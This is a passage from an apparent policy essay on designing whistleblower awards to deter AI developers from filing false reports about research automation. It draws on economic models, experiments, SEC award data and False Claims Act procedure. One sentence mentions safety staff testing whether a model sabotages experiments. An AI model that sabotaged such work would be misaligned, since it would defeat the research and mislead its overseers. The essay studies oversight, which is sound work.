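Suppose a lying developer has a 40 percent chance of a $680 million sanction and an honest one has a 35 percent chance. Lying adds only $34 million to the expected sanction, so a lie that earns the developer $50 million is still profitable. A larger award can widen the gap between the two chances by encouraging more true reports, but beyond some point it mostly attracts false ones.

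For automation reports, the danger of false tips is the better reason to withhold awards. A ruined career seriously harms one person, but a false report about how fast AI is improving could mislead a whole government. False tips could succeed most easily against loosely defined claims, such as a developer's overall speedup, which is another reason to limit awards to claims that records can prove or disprove.

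Givati also compared awards with hiring investigators. Investigators always use up resources, while an award only transfers money between parties, so awards are the better choice when false reports are unlikely to succeed. The comparison applies fairly directly to auditors, who would be expensive in this field.

Givati's later article, *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), looks for the smallest award that deters a violation. That award depends on the violator's gain relative to the sanction, what the whistleblower personally loses by reporting, and the chance that a true report fails. Minor violations can require larger awards than serious ones because their sanctions are often smaller.

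In an invented example, one insider knows of a $50 million lie, and a tip has a 50% chance of success. The regulator does not know the insider's personal cost of reporting it, which is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $10 million.

- With a sanction of $500 million, the detection probability has to be 10 percent, so the insider has to report 20 percent of the time. The expected award has to cover the lowest fifth of possible costs, up to $2 million. That takes an award of $4 million, or 0.8 percent of the sanction.
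- With a sanction of $100 million, the detection probability has to be 50 percent, so the insider has to report every time. The expected award has to cover a cost of $10 million. That takes an award of $20 million, or 20 percent of the sanction.

Cutting the sanction to a fifth of its size makes the necessary award five times as large. A legislature that wants to spare developers heavy fines would therefore have to offer whistleblowers larger awards.

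Givati suggests that young employees at a start-up may need higher awards than car workers about to retire, because they have more future earnings to lose. Much of the staff at AI developers is in the same position as those start-up employees. None of the factors that the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, listed in their rules for setting individual awards matched the three in his model. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, likewise conclude that severe retaliation calls for larger awards, but they would pair them with tougher sanctions for fraudulent reports. They also think reward programmes are unworkable where courts make too many mistakes.

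### Why the award has to stay below the sanction

If an award is larger than the sanction, a developer and an employee can make money by staging a violation. Suppose the sanction is $1 million and the award is $4 million. The developer files a report with an obvious error, the employee reports it, and they split the $3 million left after the sanction. A company with billions in revenue would be unlikely to do this, but a small company or an individual manager might.

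An employee could also falsify a figure alone, by altering the script that calculates it, and then claim to have discovered the error. The False Claims Act denies an award to anyone who planned and initiated the fraud, as Bigus and Momsen explain. A programme for automation reports would need a similar rule, but an engineer who made a change on a manager's orders should remain eligible, because that engineer may be the best witness.

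Because the award is kept below the sanction, a small sanction can leave the award too small to cover what an employee risks by reporting. The engineer with $2 million of equity needs an award of at least $4 million if there is a 50% chance of receiving it. If the sanction is $1 million, even an award of the full amount would have an expected value of only $500,000.

### Paying insiders to stay silent

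Because the sanction is larger than the award, a developer can offer a whistleblower more to stay silent than the government offers for reporting. Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent, and the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. The agent will pay the supervisor to hide evidence if hiding it is worth more to the agent than reporting it is to the supervisor. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting the evidence as the agent would pay to hide it.

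A regulator cannot match what the developer could pay for an engineer's silence. If a tip had an even chance of leading to a $680 million sanction, it would cost the developer $340 million on average. The engineer would have an expected award of $102 million and lose $2 million of equity, for a net gain of $100 million. Both would be better off if the developer paid the engineer any amount between $100 million and $340 million to keep quiet.

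This does not make the award useless, because the bribe is itself a cost of lying. If the developer knows in advance that it will have to pay the engineer at least $100 million, it will not tell a lie worth $50 million. In effect, the award sets a minimum price for silence, which for *n* insiders is

*n* × (*p* × *a* × *F* + *m* − *c*)

A developer that expects to buy everyone's silence will still report truthfully if this sum exceeds *G*.

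Having several possible informants helps even after the developer has lied. It has to pay each of them roughly the expected award, since any one of them could claim the whole award if the others stayed quiet. Leaving *m* and *c* aside, the payments add up to more than the expected sanction if

*n* × *a* > 1

With a 30 percent award, buying silence becomes unprofitable for a developer once there are four informants, compared with 11 at 10 percent. A larger award therefore deters bribery as well as encouraging tips, and it becomes more valuable as automation reduces the number of people who know how a figure was produced.

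Experiments on illegal cartels support making informants compete for a reward. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reviews an earlier experiment in which rewarding the first whistleblower led to high rates of reporting and strongly deterred price-fixing. At an AI developer, though, paying only the first informant might leave someone with half of the evidence no reason to come forward after a colleague has. A regulator could pay the first informant the most and reserve a smaller share for people who supply the missing evidence.

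It is easier to buy someone's silence in a long relationship. Butler and colleagues also describe an experiment on bribery in which amnesty and rewards for whistleblowers strongly deterred corrupt deals between strangers, but had a limited effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. Employees deal with their employer repeatedly, and a developer can offer them a promotion, a retention bonus or a generous grant of shares that vests over four years instead of a cash bribe. Spreading the payments out gives an insider a reason to stay quiet, because anyone who reports loses the payments still to come.

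An openly corrupt offer is riskier for the developer. No court would enforce it, so the insider could take the money and report anyway. The insider could also submit the offer with the tip as evidence that the developer knew its figure was false. The developer may not know whom to pay, especially if many people have access to the relevant logs and the regulator keeps informants' names secret.

Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied a further safeguard in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). In their model, shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs nothing extra but may collude with the manager, or an external auditor, who is costly but honest. Sending in the external auditor only some of the time still makes collusion less attractive. Insiders are in a similar position to the internal auditor, so a few random audits would make their silence worth less to the developer.

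### What very large awards can damage

A very large award can discourage people from raising problems inside the company. Iwasaki (2025) models an employee who can report to a compliance department or to an outside authority. As the outside award grows, internal reporting becomes more likely up to a point, then falls to zero. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), Iwasaki explains that the threat of an outside report gives internal complaints some force, but an excessive award tempts employees to skip internal reporting and pursue the award.

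An employee who notices before a report is filed that a ratio leaves out subagents can get it corrected in an afternoon, and the regulator then receives a true figure. But an employee hoping for $204 million might prefer to let the false report go out. The programme could reduce this temptation by dating a tip from the employee's internal warning, so that they keep their priority for an award if the developer ignores it. It could also pay a modest sum to someone whose internal warning led to a correction. Neither measure would help much if the executives who receive the warning ordered the false figure.

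Large awards may also affect hiring. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) argues that employers may turn down productive candidates who seem likely to become whistleblowers. AI developers could look for signs of this in a candidate's public statements on safety. The people they hired would be less willing to report, and quite possibly less careful about safety in general.

*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes work by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan that also finds a middle range to be best, because awards that are too small fail to motivate people and awards that are too large can reduce whistleblowing. In these models, a larger award is not always better, but none of them gives a dollar figure for an AI developer. The $102 million expected award in the table is so far above a plausible personal cost that a legislator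 could cut it substantially without worrying that engineers would stay silent for lack of money.

### Does money displace conscience?

So far the calculation has held *m*, the value of reporting apart from money, fixed. But people report for different reasons, and the award or the sanction may strengthen or weaken those reasons.

Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur examined these reasons in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2009). The whistleblowers in their model receive no award. Some want to clear their conscience, others want what is best for society, and others want to harm the employer. For each motive, they consider how readily an agency should act on tips and how large the sanction should be.

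The sanction's effect on an engineer's willingness to report depends on the engineer's motive. An engineer with a guilty conscience may feel better for having reported, whatever happens next. One who thinks about the consequences may hold back if the sanction seems out of proportion to the lie, perhaps because hundreds of colleagues could lose their jobs. One who wants revenge will be keener to report the larger the sanction is, and less careful about whether the tip is true. A regulator that hears mostly from vengeful informants should therefore check tips more carefully before acting. It usually can't tell what an informant's motive is, so it needs evidence that holds up regardless.

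Many people also object to payment on principle. Nyreröd, in *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, quotes the US senator Harry Reid, who in 1998 attacked the tax authority's payments to informants as a "Reward for Rats Program". The European Commission worried in 2018 that rewards would make whistleblowing look like a commercial transaction. Nyreröd replies that appeals to purer motives have not brought enough people forward, because reporting usually harms the whistleblower. Experiments can test whether payment weakens those motives.

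Butler and colleagues ran one such experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They set up small firms, each with a manager and two employees, and six other participants played the public. A manager could double the firm's shared fund by "breaking the law", which took money from every member of the public and benefited the employees. The researchers asked each employee whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee 5 units ($2.50) and the manager 14. In half the conditions, the employee also received a reward of 10 units, and so made a small profit.

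The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the misconduct cost it money, and whether members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

| Public knows of its losses | Public can send messages | Without reward | With reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19 percent | 59 percent |
| No | Yes | 9 percent | 40 percent |
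| Yes | No | 23 percent | 21 percent |
| Yes | Yes | 18 percent | 57 percent |

The reward raised reporting by at least 30 percentage points in three of the four cases. It had no effect in the fourth, where the public knew of its losses but could not send messages. Butler and colleagues suggest that employees in that case may have had stronger moral reasons to report, which the reward displaced, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Managers seemed to break the law less often when rewards were available, though there were too few cases to be sure.

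A false automation report would probably resemble the case in which the reward worked best, because its harm to the public is hard to see and a confidential tip exposes the whistleblower to little public judgement. However, the participants were students risking $2.50. Their behavior is evidence that modest payments can work alongside moral motives, but weaker evidence of what people would do if their careers were at risk.

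Fiorin (2020), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Some knew that the ministry might punish absentees. In this group, 15 percent of those offered no payment reported a recent absence, compared with 10 percent of those offered money, according to Bocconi University. Among employees guaranteed that their reports would not reach the government, payment raised reporting from 6 percent to 12 percent (Fiorin 2023). People seem to have disliked being paid to harm a colleague.

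This matters for how a programme describes its awards and whom it punishes. An engineer who is comfortable taking a share of a corporate fine may be very uncomfortable taking money for getting a colleague dismissed. Having named executives certify reports could also make some insiders less willing to be paid for a tip, because they would be helping to convict someone they know.

Survey results are similarly mixed. In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare rewards, penalties, duties to report and legal protection. In some cases, offering a reward led to less reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which an award programme also reduced reporting in certain contexts, compared with no award. The experiment tests the explanation that money can shift a person's attention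 from whether reporting is right to whether the payment is enough.

If that is how people think, small awards are the dangerous ones. Suppose that offering any award takes away an amount *k* of the insider's moral motivation. The insider then reports if

*p* × *a* × *F* + *m* − *k* > *c*

The programme reduces reporting if *k* is larger than the expected award. With a $1 million sanction, *k* would have to exceed $150,000, which is quite possible for an engineer who cares about the subject and already earns a high salary. With the revenue-based sanction, it would have to exceed $102 million. A government that can offer only a token payment might do better to offer none and spend the money on protecting people who report.

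It could also tell staff that they have a duty to report. In a laboratory experiment described in *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that rewards, fines for silence and simple commands all made people more likely to report misconduct. A command costs almost nothing and does not turn a moral decision into a financial one. But people also need to believe that a report will have consequences. In another laboratory study, *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), whistleblowing systems could deter misconduct when punishment was severe and certain.

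### A share of the sanction or a fixed sum

Most US programmes pay a share of the money the government collects. This takes little or no public money, and the award grows with the seriousness of the case. But the insider gets nothing if the regulator settles for a corrected report, if a court overturns the fine, or if the developer goes bankrupt. In all three cases the tip may have been true and useful, and the insider still suffers the full personal consequences of reporting.

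A public fund could instead pay a fixed sum for proof that a report was false. Suppose a tip has a 60 percent chance of proving the falsehood and a 50 percent chance of leading to a sanction. A fixed award of $4 million would then be worth $2.4 million on average, enough to cover the engineer's $2 million of equity. An award of 30 percent of a $1 million sanction would be worth $150,000 on average. With a fixed sum, the insider also doesn't have to guess how large the sanction will be.

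However, a fixed sum changes only the insider's incentives. The developer still faces a sanction of $1 million at most, and it will lie if the gain is larger, unless exposure would hurt it in some other way, for example by driving away customers or forcing it to adopt the precautions it was trying to avoid. A $4 million award also exceeds the $1 million sanction, which brings back the danger of staged violations. The fund would have to refuse to pay for reports of trivial errors, or to pay anyone who helped create the falsehood for profit.

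Combining a fixed award with a percentage of the sanction would avoid some of these problems. The fund could guarantee $4 million for proof of a material falsehood, and pay 30 percent of the sanction instead when that is more, which happens once the sanction passes $13.3 million. The fund would not need a minimum sanction like that of the US anti-money-laundering programme, which pays only if the sanction reaches $1 million. In the experiment reported in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, minimum thresholds made people more likely to delay a report while the fraud grew.

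A cap would limit the largest awards, but it would also make silence cheaper to buy. If the cap is $50 million and an engineer has an even chance of winning an award and $2 million of equity at risk, the minimum price of the engineer's silence falls from $100 million to $23 million. A developer could then pay two insiders $46 million to stay silent and still profit from a lie worth $50 million. The lie would be unprofitable if the developer had to pay a third. A cap is therefore safer for figures that many people can check than for those that only an analyst and a manager understand.

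Insiders have to be able to rely on whichever formula the government chooses. Until 2006 the IRS could decide whether to pay informants, and paid no more than 15 percent of what it collected. Congress then made awards mandatory, raised them to between 15 and 30 percent, and gave whistleblowers the right to appeal. Six years later the IRS paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, who had revealed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans evade tax. An engineer deciding whether to risk $2 million can estimate the value of a mandatory award, but has to allow for the chance that a discretionary one won't be paid.

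## Evidence from the SEC's award programme

The SEC's award programme is the closest thing to a test of whether paying insiders makes companies report honestly. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Some of the programme's detailed rules about who can collect an award, and for what, would work badly at an AI developer.

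### How a tip becomes an award

A whistleblower qualifies for an award by voluntarily giving the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The information is original if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis. The analysis can draw on public documents if it reveals something the public does not generally know. The tip is voluntary only if it arrives before the SEC or another authority asks the person about the matter.

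An award is 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who helped investigators understand complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but had received nothing by the time of the final order because the SEC had collected nothing. When 30 percent would be $5 million or less and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong, the SEC presumes it will pay the full 30 percent. In larger cases it weighs the importance of the information and the whistleblower's help against any delay or part in the misconduct. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

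The SEC's requirement that sanctions exceed $1 million would be a problem for AI laws with small fines. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never qualify a whistleblower for an award under the same rule.

A whistleblower can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. But according to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, they must tell the SEC who they are before collecting an award, so that it can check their eligibility. The SEC keeps the name confidential and usually removes the name of the case from the award orders it publishes. About a quarter of award winners in fiscal 2021 had filed anonymously, according to the law firm site SEC Whistleblower Advocate. Anonymity would protect an engineer who shared a dashboard with 200 colleagues much better than it would protect the only analyst who knew how a figure was calculated.

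The SEC does not require employees to report internally first, but it rewards them for doing so. An internal report can raise the percentage they are awarded. If they go to the SEC within 120 days of that report, the SEC treats their tip as having arrived on the day they reported internally, which keeps them ahead of later informants. Employees can also win an award when the company reports itself. In fiscal 2024 the SEC awarded more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal complaints had led their employer to investigate and then report its own misconduct.

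About 75 percent of the fiscal 2021 award recipients had raised their concerns internally. This slightly eases the theoretical worry that large awards would stop people from reporting problems to their employers. But the figure covers only people who won awards, and many of them may have complained to a manager long before they thought of an award.

### Who can't claim, and what that would mean for safety staff

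The SEC's rules generally bar several groups from claiming awards for evidence they receive through their jobs. These include employees who mainly do compliance or internal audit work, staff of outside firms hired for such work or to investigate a suspected violation, accountants carrying out audits that securities law requires, and executives who hear of a problem from a subordinate. Lawyers usually cannot claim for what their clients tell them in confidence. Companies already pay most of these people to find violations, and an award might tempt them to let a problem grow and then take it to the government.

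Exceptions usually allow compliance staff, auditors and executives to claim an award once 120 days have passed since they reported the information to a supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer. They can claim sooner if they reasonably believe that a tip to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

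The invented developer reported a ratio of 2, while the ratio in its logs was 4. Under these rules, its infrastructure engineers could claim an award, but the lawyers who commented on drafts of the report probably could not. The analyst is probably the best witness, but the developer could argue that helping to prepare a legally required filing is compliance work.

Safety and evaluation staff would have a similar problem. Someone who tests whether a model sabotages experiments is doing research. Once a law requires the developer to report sabotage, the same tests begin to look like compliance work, so each new reporting duty could make more of the safety staff ineligible for awards. A developer could speed this up by renaming the safety team a compliance team.

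The 120-day wait is longer than the roughly 91 days between quarterly reports. An evaluator who noticed a false figure on the day of filing and told a supervisor at once would still be waiting when the next report went out. The exception for urgent cases might not help, because it concerns financial injury, and a false figure about research automation could endanger the public without costing investors anything.

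A programme for automation reports could apply the exclusion only to people whose formal job is to check the report, and state that running evaluations, monitoring agents and compiling data do not count as checking. A 30-day wait would let the excluded staff come forward before the next quarterly filing. Outside evaluators are a harder case, since a developer will hesitate to open its systems to people who could earn millions by finding an error. A legal duty to report false figures to the regulator would suit these evaluators better than an award.

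### The record since 2021

Total awards have varied widely from year to year. The figures below come from JD Supra's *Takeaways from the SEC Whistleblower Office's Annual Report* for the first two years, Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts* for 2023, the SEC's reports for 2024 and 2025, and WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) for 2026. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

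| Fiscal year | Total awards | Recipients | Average per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $564 million | 108 | $5.2 million |
| 2022 | $229 million | 103 | $2.2 million |
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The number of tips to the SEC has mostly gone up, but two people sent many of the recent ones. The SEC received 3,620 tips in fiscal 2014, 6,911 in 2020, 12,322 in 2022, 18,354 in 2023, about 24,980 in 2024 and about 27,000 in 2025. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, pointed out that two people had sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024, then a record year. The same two sent nearly 7,000 in 2023 and about 12,000 in 2025. Excluding their tips, the totals were roughly 11,400 in 2023, 11,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, so the number fell slightly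 in 2024.

Very few tips lead to an award. The 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024 equal less than 1 percent of the 5,282 tips sent in fiscal 2018. An earlier year is the better comparison because cases take years, and most of the 2024 recipients sent their tips much earlier. About 62 percent of those recipients were insiders. Employees with documents must have much better odds than outsiders who only suspect wrongdoing, though the published figures do not show how much better.

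### Why awards fell

Part of the fall is chance, because a few very large cases dominate the totals. The largest award so far, nearly $279 million, accounts for almost half of the fiscal 2023 total, and two people shared about $98 million in 2024. Without those awards, the totals would have been about $320 million in 2023 and $157 million in 2024, so the drop to $60 million in 2025 would still be steep.

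The SEC pays whistleblower awards from a fund that it fills with money from sanctions, and the fund still held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025.

Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* calculates that the SEC granted about 15.6 percent of the claims it decided in fiscal 2025, down from 34.5 percent the year before. Whistleblower Network News also reported that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. The SEC may have become stricter, or it may have been clearing out weak claims. In fiscal 2025 it issued 198 preliminary decisions under a shortened procedure for straightforward denials, and it barred five people from the programme for repeatedly filing frivolous claims, up from one in 2024.

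Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents employees, links the slowdown in enforcement to a 17 percent cut in the SEC's staff and to the new administration's priorities. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026), who writes for another firm with whistleblower clients, suspects that the agency is becoming less generous but still sees strong support for the programme inside it. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a partner at a firm that represents whistleblowers, found "reason for cautious optimism" in the 2025 figures, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). The partial recovery in 2026 somewhat supports his view. All these firms have a commercial interest in a generous programme and in persuading potential clients that it still works.

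Total payouts recovered late in the year. On 10 August, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) still described the increase in total payouts as marginal. By the end of September, the total was more than two and a half times that of 2025.

A decline in enforcement will probably matter more over the next few years. WilmerHale counts 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. The money the SEC ordered companies and individuals to pay fell from $8.2 billion in 2024 to $1.095 billion in 2026. The SEC pays awards after it collects sanctions, so this decline probably explains little of the drop in awards in 2025, but it limits what the SEC can pay out later. If tips had led to every dollar ordered in fiscal 2026, and the SEC collected it all and paid the maximum share, awards would total about $330 million. The SEC's leaders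 say they do not measure success by case counts or dollar amounts.

The legal range for awards stayed at 10 to 30 percent throughout these swings. A mandatory percentage protects a whistleblower against a stingy award, but not against an agency that brings fewer cases or reads the eligibility rules more strictly. An engineer who sent a tip in 2023, encouraged by that year's $600 million in awards, would have had to wait for a decision from an SEC that had since changed considerably. Outsiders would find it even harder to judge a programme for automation reports, which might pay only one award every few years because there are so few developers.

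### Do awards bring in more tips?

Supporters of awards often merge three claims: that awards bring in more tips, that tips improve enforcement, and that the prospect of tips makes companies report more honestly. The first could be true without the others, for example if a programme attracted thousands of useless tips.

The growth since 2014 fits the first claim, but the SEC's figures don't show how many tips would have arrived without awards. Tips rose by 77 percent in fiscal 2021, when many more people were trading shares and cryptocurrencies from home and had new grounds for complaint. Tips rose again in 2025, while awards fell by three-quarters. People may respond slowly to news about awards, or money may matter less to them than the programme's supporters assume.

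The raw count of tips is also a poor measure of how many insiders with evidence come forward. Someone with no job at risk has almost nothing to lose by sending a tip, and two people sent some 33,000 tips in three years, so the total can rise without more insiders reporting. Experiments such as the one in Santa Barbara are better evidence that money changes behaviour, although the stakes there were tiny. Rewards probably do lead to more tips, but it is much less certain how many of the extra tips come from people who know something.

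### Do tips improve enforcement?

Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 had contributed significantly to one already under way.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared SEC and Department of Justice enforcement actions for false financial reporting with and without whistleblowers. Cases with a whistleblower had higher penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives, and regulators began proceedings sooner. One of the study's two sources of whistleblower data was a set of 934 complaints made from 2002 to 2010 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). This federal agency handles complaints of retaliation against employees who report financial misconduct, and it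 has to pass their allegations to the SEC. The researchers looked for the companies named in these complaints among the enforcement actions.

An earlier version of the study gives a sense of the size of the effect. In it, Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, examined 1,133 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. They adjusted for the size of the company, the length and seriousness of the violation, and whether the company had cooperated. Whistleblowers were associated with:

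- $76.96 million more in penalties against the company
- $39.29 million more in penalties against employees
- prison sentences 21.55 months longer

The researchers' main estimate is that whistleblowers enabled regulators to obtain an extra $16.86 billion, about a fifth of all penalties in the sample. They calculated this by multiplying the two penalty figures by 145 cases.

That estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for the severity of each fraud. Employees may be more likely to speak up about the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway, and the stock-price falls and violation counts used in the adjustment measure severity only partly. The study also leaves out every allegation that led to no enforcement action, so it cannot show how often a tip achieves anything. Call and colleagues say explicitly that they were not testing any particular award programme.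 Most of the period they studied came before the SEC's programme existed, so their whistleblowers mostly came forward without the prospect of an SEC award. People drawn by money might bring better or worse evidence.

The earlier version also found that cases with whistleblowers lasted about 10 months longer in total, an increase of 10.9 percent, which implies that a typical case ran for more than seven years. Regulators might well start sooner and still take longer to finish because they have more to investigate.

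The regulator must also be able to understand the tips it receives. Call and colleagues cite the case of Harry Markopolos, who tried for nine years to alert the SEC to Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. He reported his concerns five times, but the SEC failed to act on them. A new AI regulator could not make much use of an engineer's cluster logs without staff who can read them.

### Does the prospect of tips make reports more honest?

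The claim that rewards deter false reporting matters most for automation reports, because the regulator wants accurate figures more than fines. It is also the hardest claim to test, because nobody can count the false reports that companies decided not to make.

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation for speaking up between 2003 and 2010, according to *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Compared with similar companies, these showed significantly less financial misreporting and less aggressive tax avoidance for at least two years after the year of the complaint. Wilde's explanation, quoted in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that managers take a complaint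 as a warning that regulators may look at them more closely.

But these managers were reacting to a whistleblower who had already come forward, whereas an award programme is supposed to influence managers who only fear that someone might. The sample also leaves out employees who reported misconduct without filing a retaliation complaint, so it may over-represent companies where the conflict was worst. Auditors may also account for part of the improvement. Lee and Qin, of the University of Melbourne, found that companies facing whistleblower allegations paid significantly higher audit fees, whether or not the allegations had substance. Of these companies, those whose auditors did more work in the year of the allegation were less likely to have to correct that year's accounts later.

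Two studies examine the Dodd-Frank programme itself. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that the programme affected to different degrees. Some states already had their own versions of the False Claims Act, which could reward an employee for exposing a fraud that cost the state money, including through shares held by its pension funds. Companies subject to those laws before 2010 were the comparison group, because the new federal awards added less to their risk of being reported. Accounting fraud fell at the other companies relative to that group.

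This design is better than a before-and-after comparison because both groups went through the financial crisis and the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act. It still assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the programme, and companies that attract state pension funds may differ from others in size and in how closely investors watch them. Researchers also see only the frauds that somebody detects or that leave statistical traces. If awards make detection more likely, the number of known frauds could rise even while the true number falls.

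Wiedman and Zhu (2023) studied a milder kind of dishonesty, aggressive financial reporting. An early summary of their work, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), describes one of their measures, which uses accruals. These are amounts that a company records before cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. A company can make itself look more profitable by recording such sales too early. The researchers estimated a normal level of accruals and treated departures from it as a sign of aggressive reporting. They concluded that the programme deterred such reporting.

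Unusual accruals can also have innocent causes, such as a large order in the last week of the year, so this measure is a noisy guide to dishonesty. The accounting manipulation it is meant to detect is still more relevant to automation reports than outright fraud is, because a developer is more likely to stretch a definition than to invent a number.

The same post describes an earlier study, which found that companies that had lobbied on the programme had weaker internal compliance systems than other companies and put less emphasis on employee reporting. Around the main events leading up to the programme, share prices of US companies rose relative to Canadian and global benchmarks, which suggests that investors expected the programme to do more good than harm. The price rise is weak evidence, because the programme was part of a large and much-discussed law.

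Taken together, the studies make it more likely than not that the prospect of tips improves financial reporting somewhat. They do not show how much an award of a given size improves honesty, so they cannot provide the detection probability for the developer's calculation.

### How automation reports differ from financial statements

Only 11 percent of tips to the SEC's programme in fiscal 2025 concerned corporate disclosures and financials, the category closest to a false automation report, while 28 percent concerned market manipulation and 27 percent concerned fraudulent securities offerings. The programme's overall record therefore provides relatively little evidence about false company reports, and those reports have supports that automation reports mostly lack.

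The most obvious difference between accounting fraud and false reports about automated research is that accounting already has standards. A finance employee whose company records revenue too early can point to the rule that fixes when revenue counts, and investigators already know that rule. An engineer who thinks an agent-hour figure is false has no such standard until a regulator writes one. Decades of disputes have also clarified what accounting terms mean in awkward cases, whereas any definition of an agent-hour would be new.

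Some outsiders can also detect fraud from published financial statements. About 38 percent of award recipients in fiscal 2024 were outsiders, a category that can include investors, competitors and market observers. If automation reports are confidential, hardly anyone outside the developer could detect a false one, and a reward programme for AI would depend almost entirely on insiders.

A whistleblower's award depends on the size of the sanctions, and investors' losses help to make those large. The SEC (2026) reports that it obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, of which $752 million was repayment of improper gains with interest and only $343 million, less than a third, was civil penalties. A developer that understates its automation to a regulator may not have taken anyone's money, and then the award has to come from the penalty alone. A legislature could make up the difference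 with penalties based on revenue, or by making developers give up what they gained from the falsehood. That gain would be hard to calculate if it were a month's head start on a new model. If the developer gave investors the same false figure, securities law might provide a separate sanction.

Speed also matters more for reports on AI research automation than for financial accounts. Investors may still be compensated for an accounting fraud that regulators take seven years to prove. Proving in 2033 that a developer's 2026 automation figure was false would be mostly of historical interest, because the government needed an accurate figure in 2026 to decide what to do then. The threat of a late sanction can still deter a developer, but only if the people who sign the report expect the regulator to pursue the case years later.

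Automation reports have some advantages. Computers automatically record much of what agents do. Because only a few developers would file reports, a regulator would know in advance which systems and people to ask about. It could probably read every tip within days.

The lack of auditors is the hardest difference to make up for. Independent auditors check public companies' annual accounts, and Lee and Qin's results suggest that auditors respond when a whistleblower appears. The research on the SEC's programme therefore measures what whistleblowers add to regular audits. None of it tests whether whistleblowers can be an effective check where there is little auditing, as they would need to be in a programme for automation reports.

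## Evidence from qui tam suits under the False Claims Act

The SEC decides what happens to a tip, so a whistleblower with good evidence gets nothing if the agency is short of staff or chooses not to act. The False Claims Act lets the whistleblower take the case to court. Congress passed the Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and in 1986 it raised the rewards and made private suits easier to bring. The suits also leave court records, which researchers can study more easily than the SEC's confidential tips.

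### How a suit works

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, describe five steps:

1. The relator files a complaint in a federal court under seal, which means that the government learns of the suit but the defendant and the public do not. If the relator talks about it publicly, the court can dismiss the case.
2. The Justice Department investigates, together with the agency that lost the money. It has 60 days at first, but courts extend this by six months at a time, and most cases stay sealed for about two years.
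3. The department decides whether to join the case. If it declines, the relator can go on alone.
4. The court lifts the seal, and the two sides fight the case or settle it. This took another 1.3 years on average in the suits that Dey and colleagues studied.
5. If the suit succeeds, the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery in a case the department joined, and 25 to 30 percent in one it declined.

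A defendant who loses owes up to three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the government lost $10 million, the recovery could reach $30 million before penalties. From that $30 million, the relator would get between $4.5 million and $7.5 million if the department had joined the suit, and between $7.5 million and $9 million if it had declined to join.

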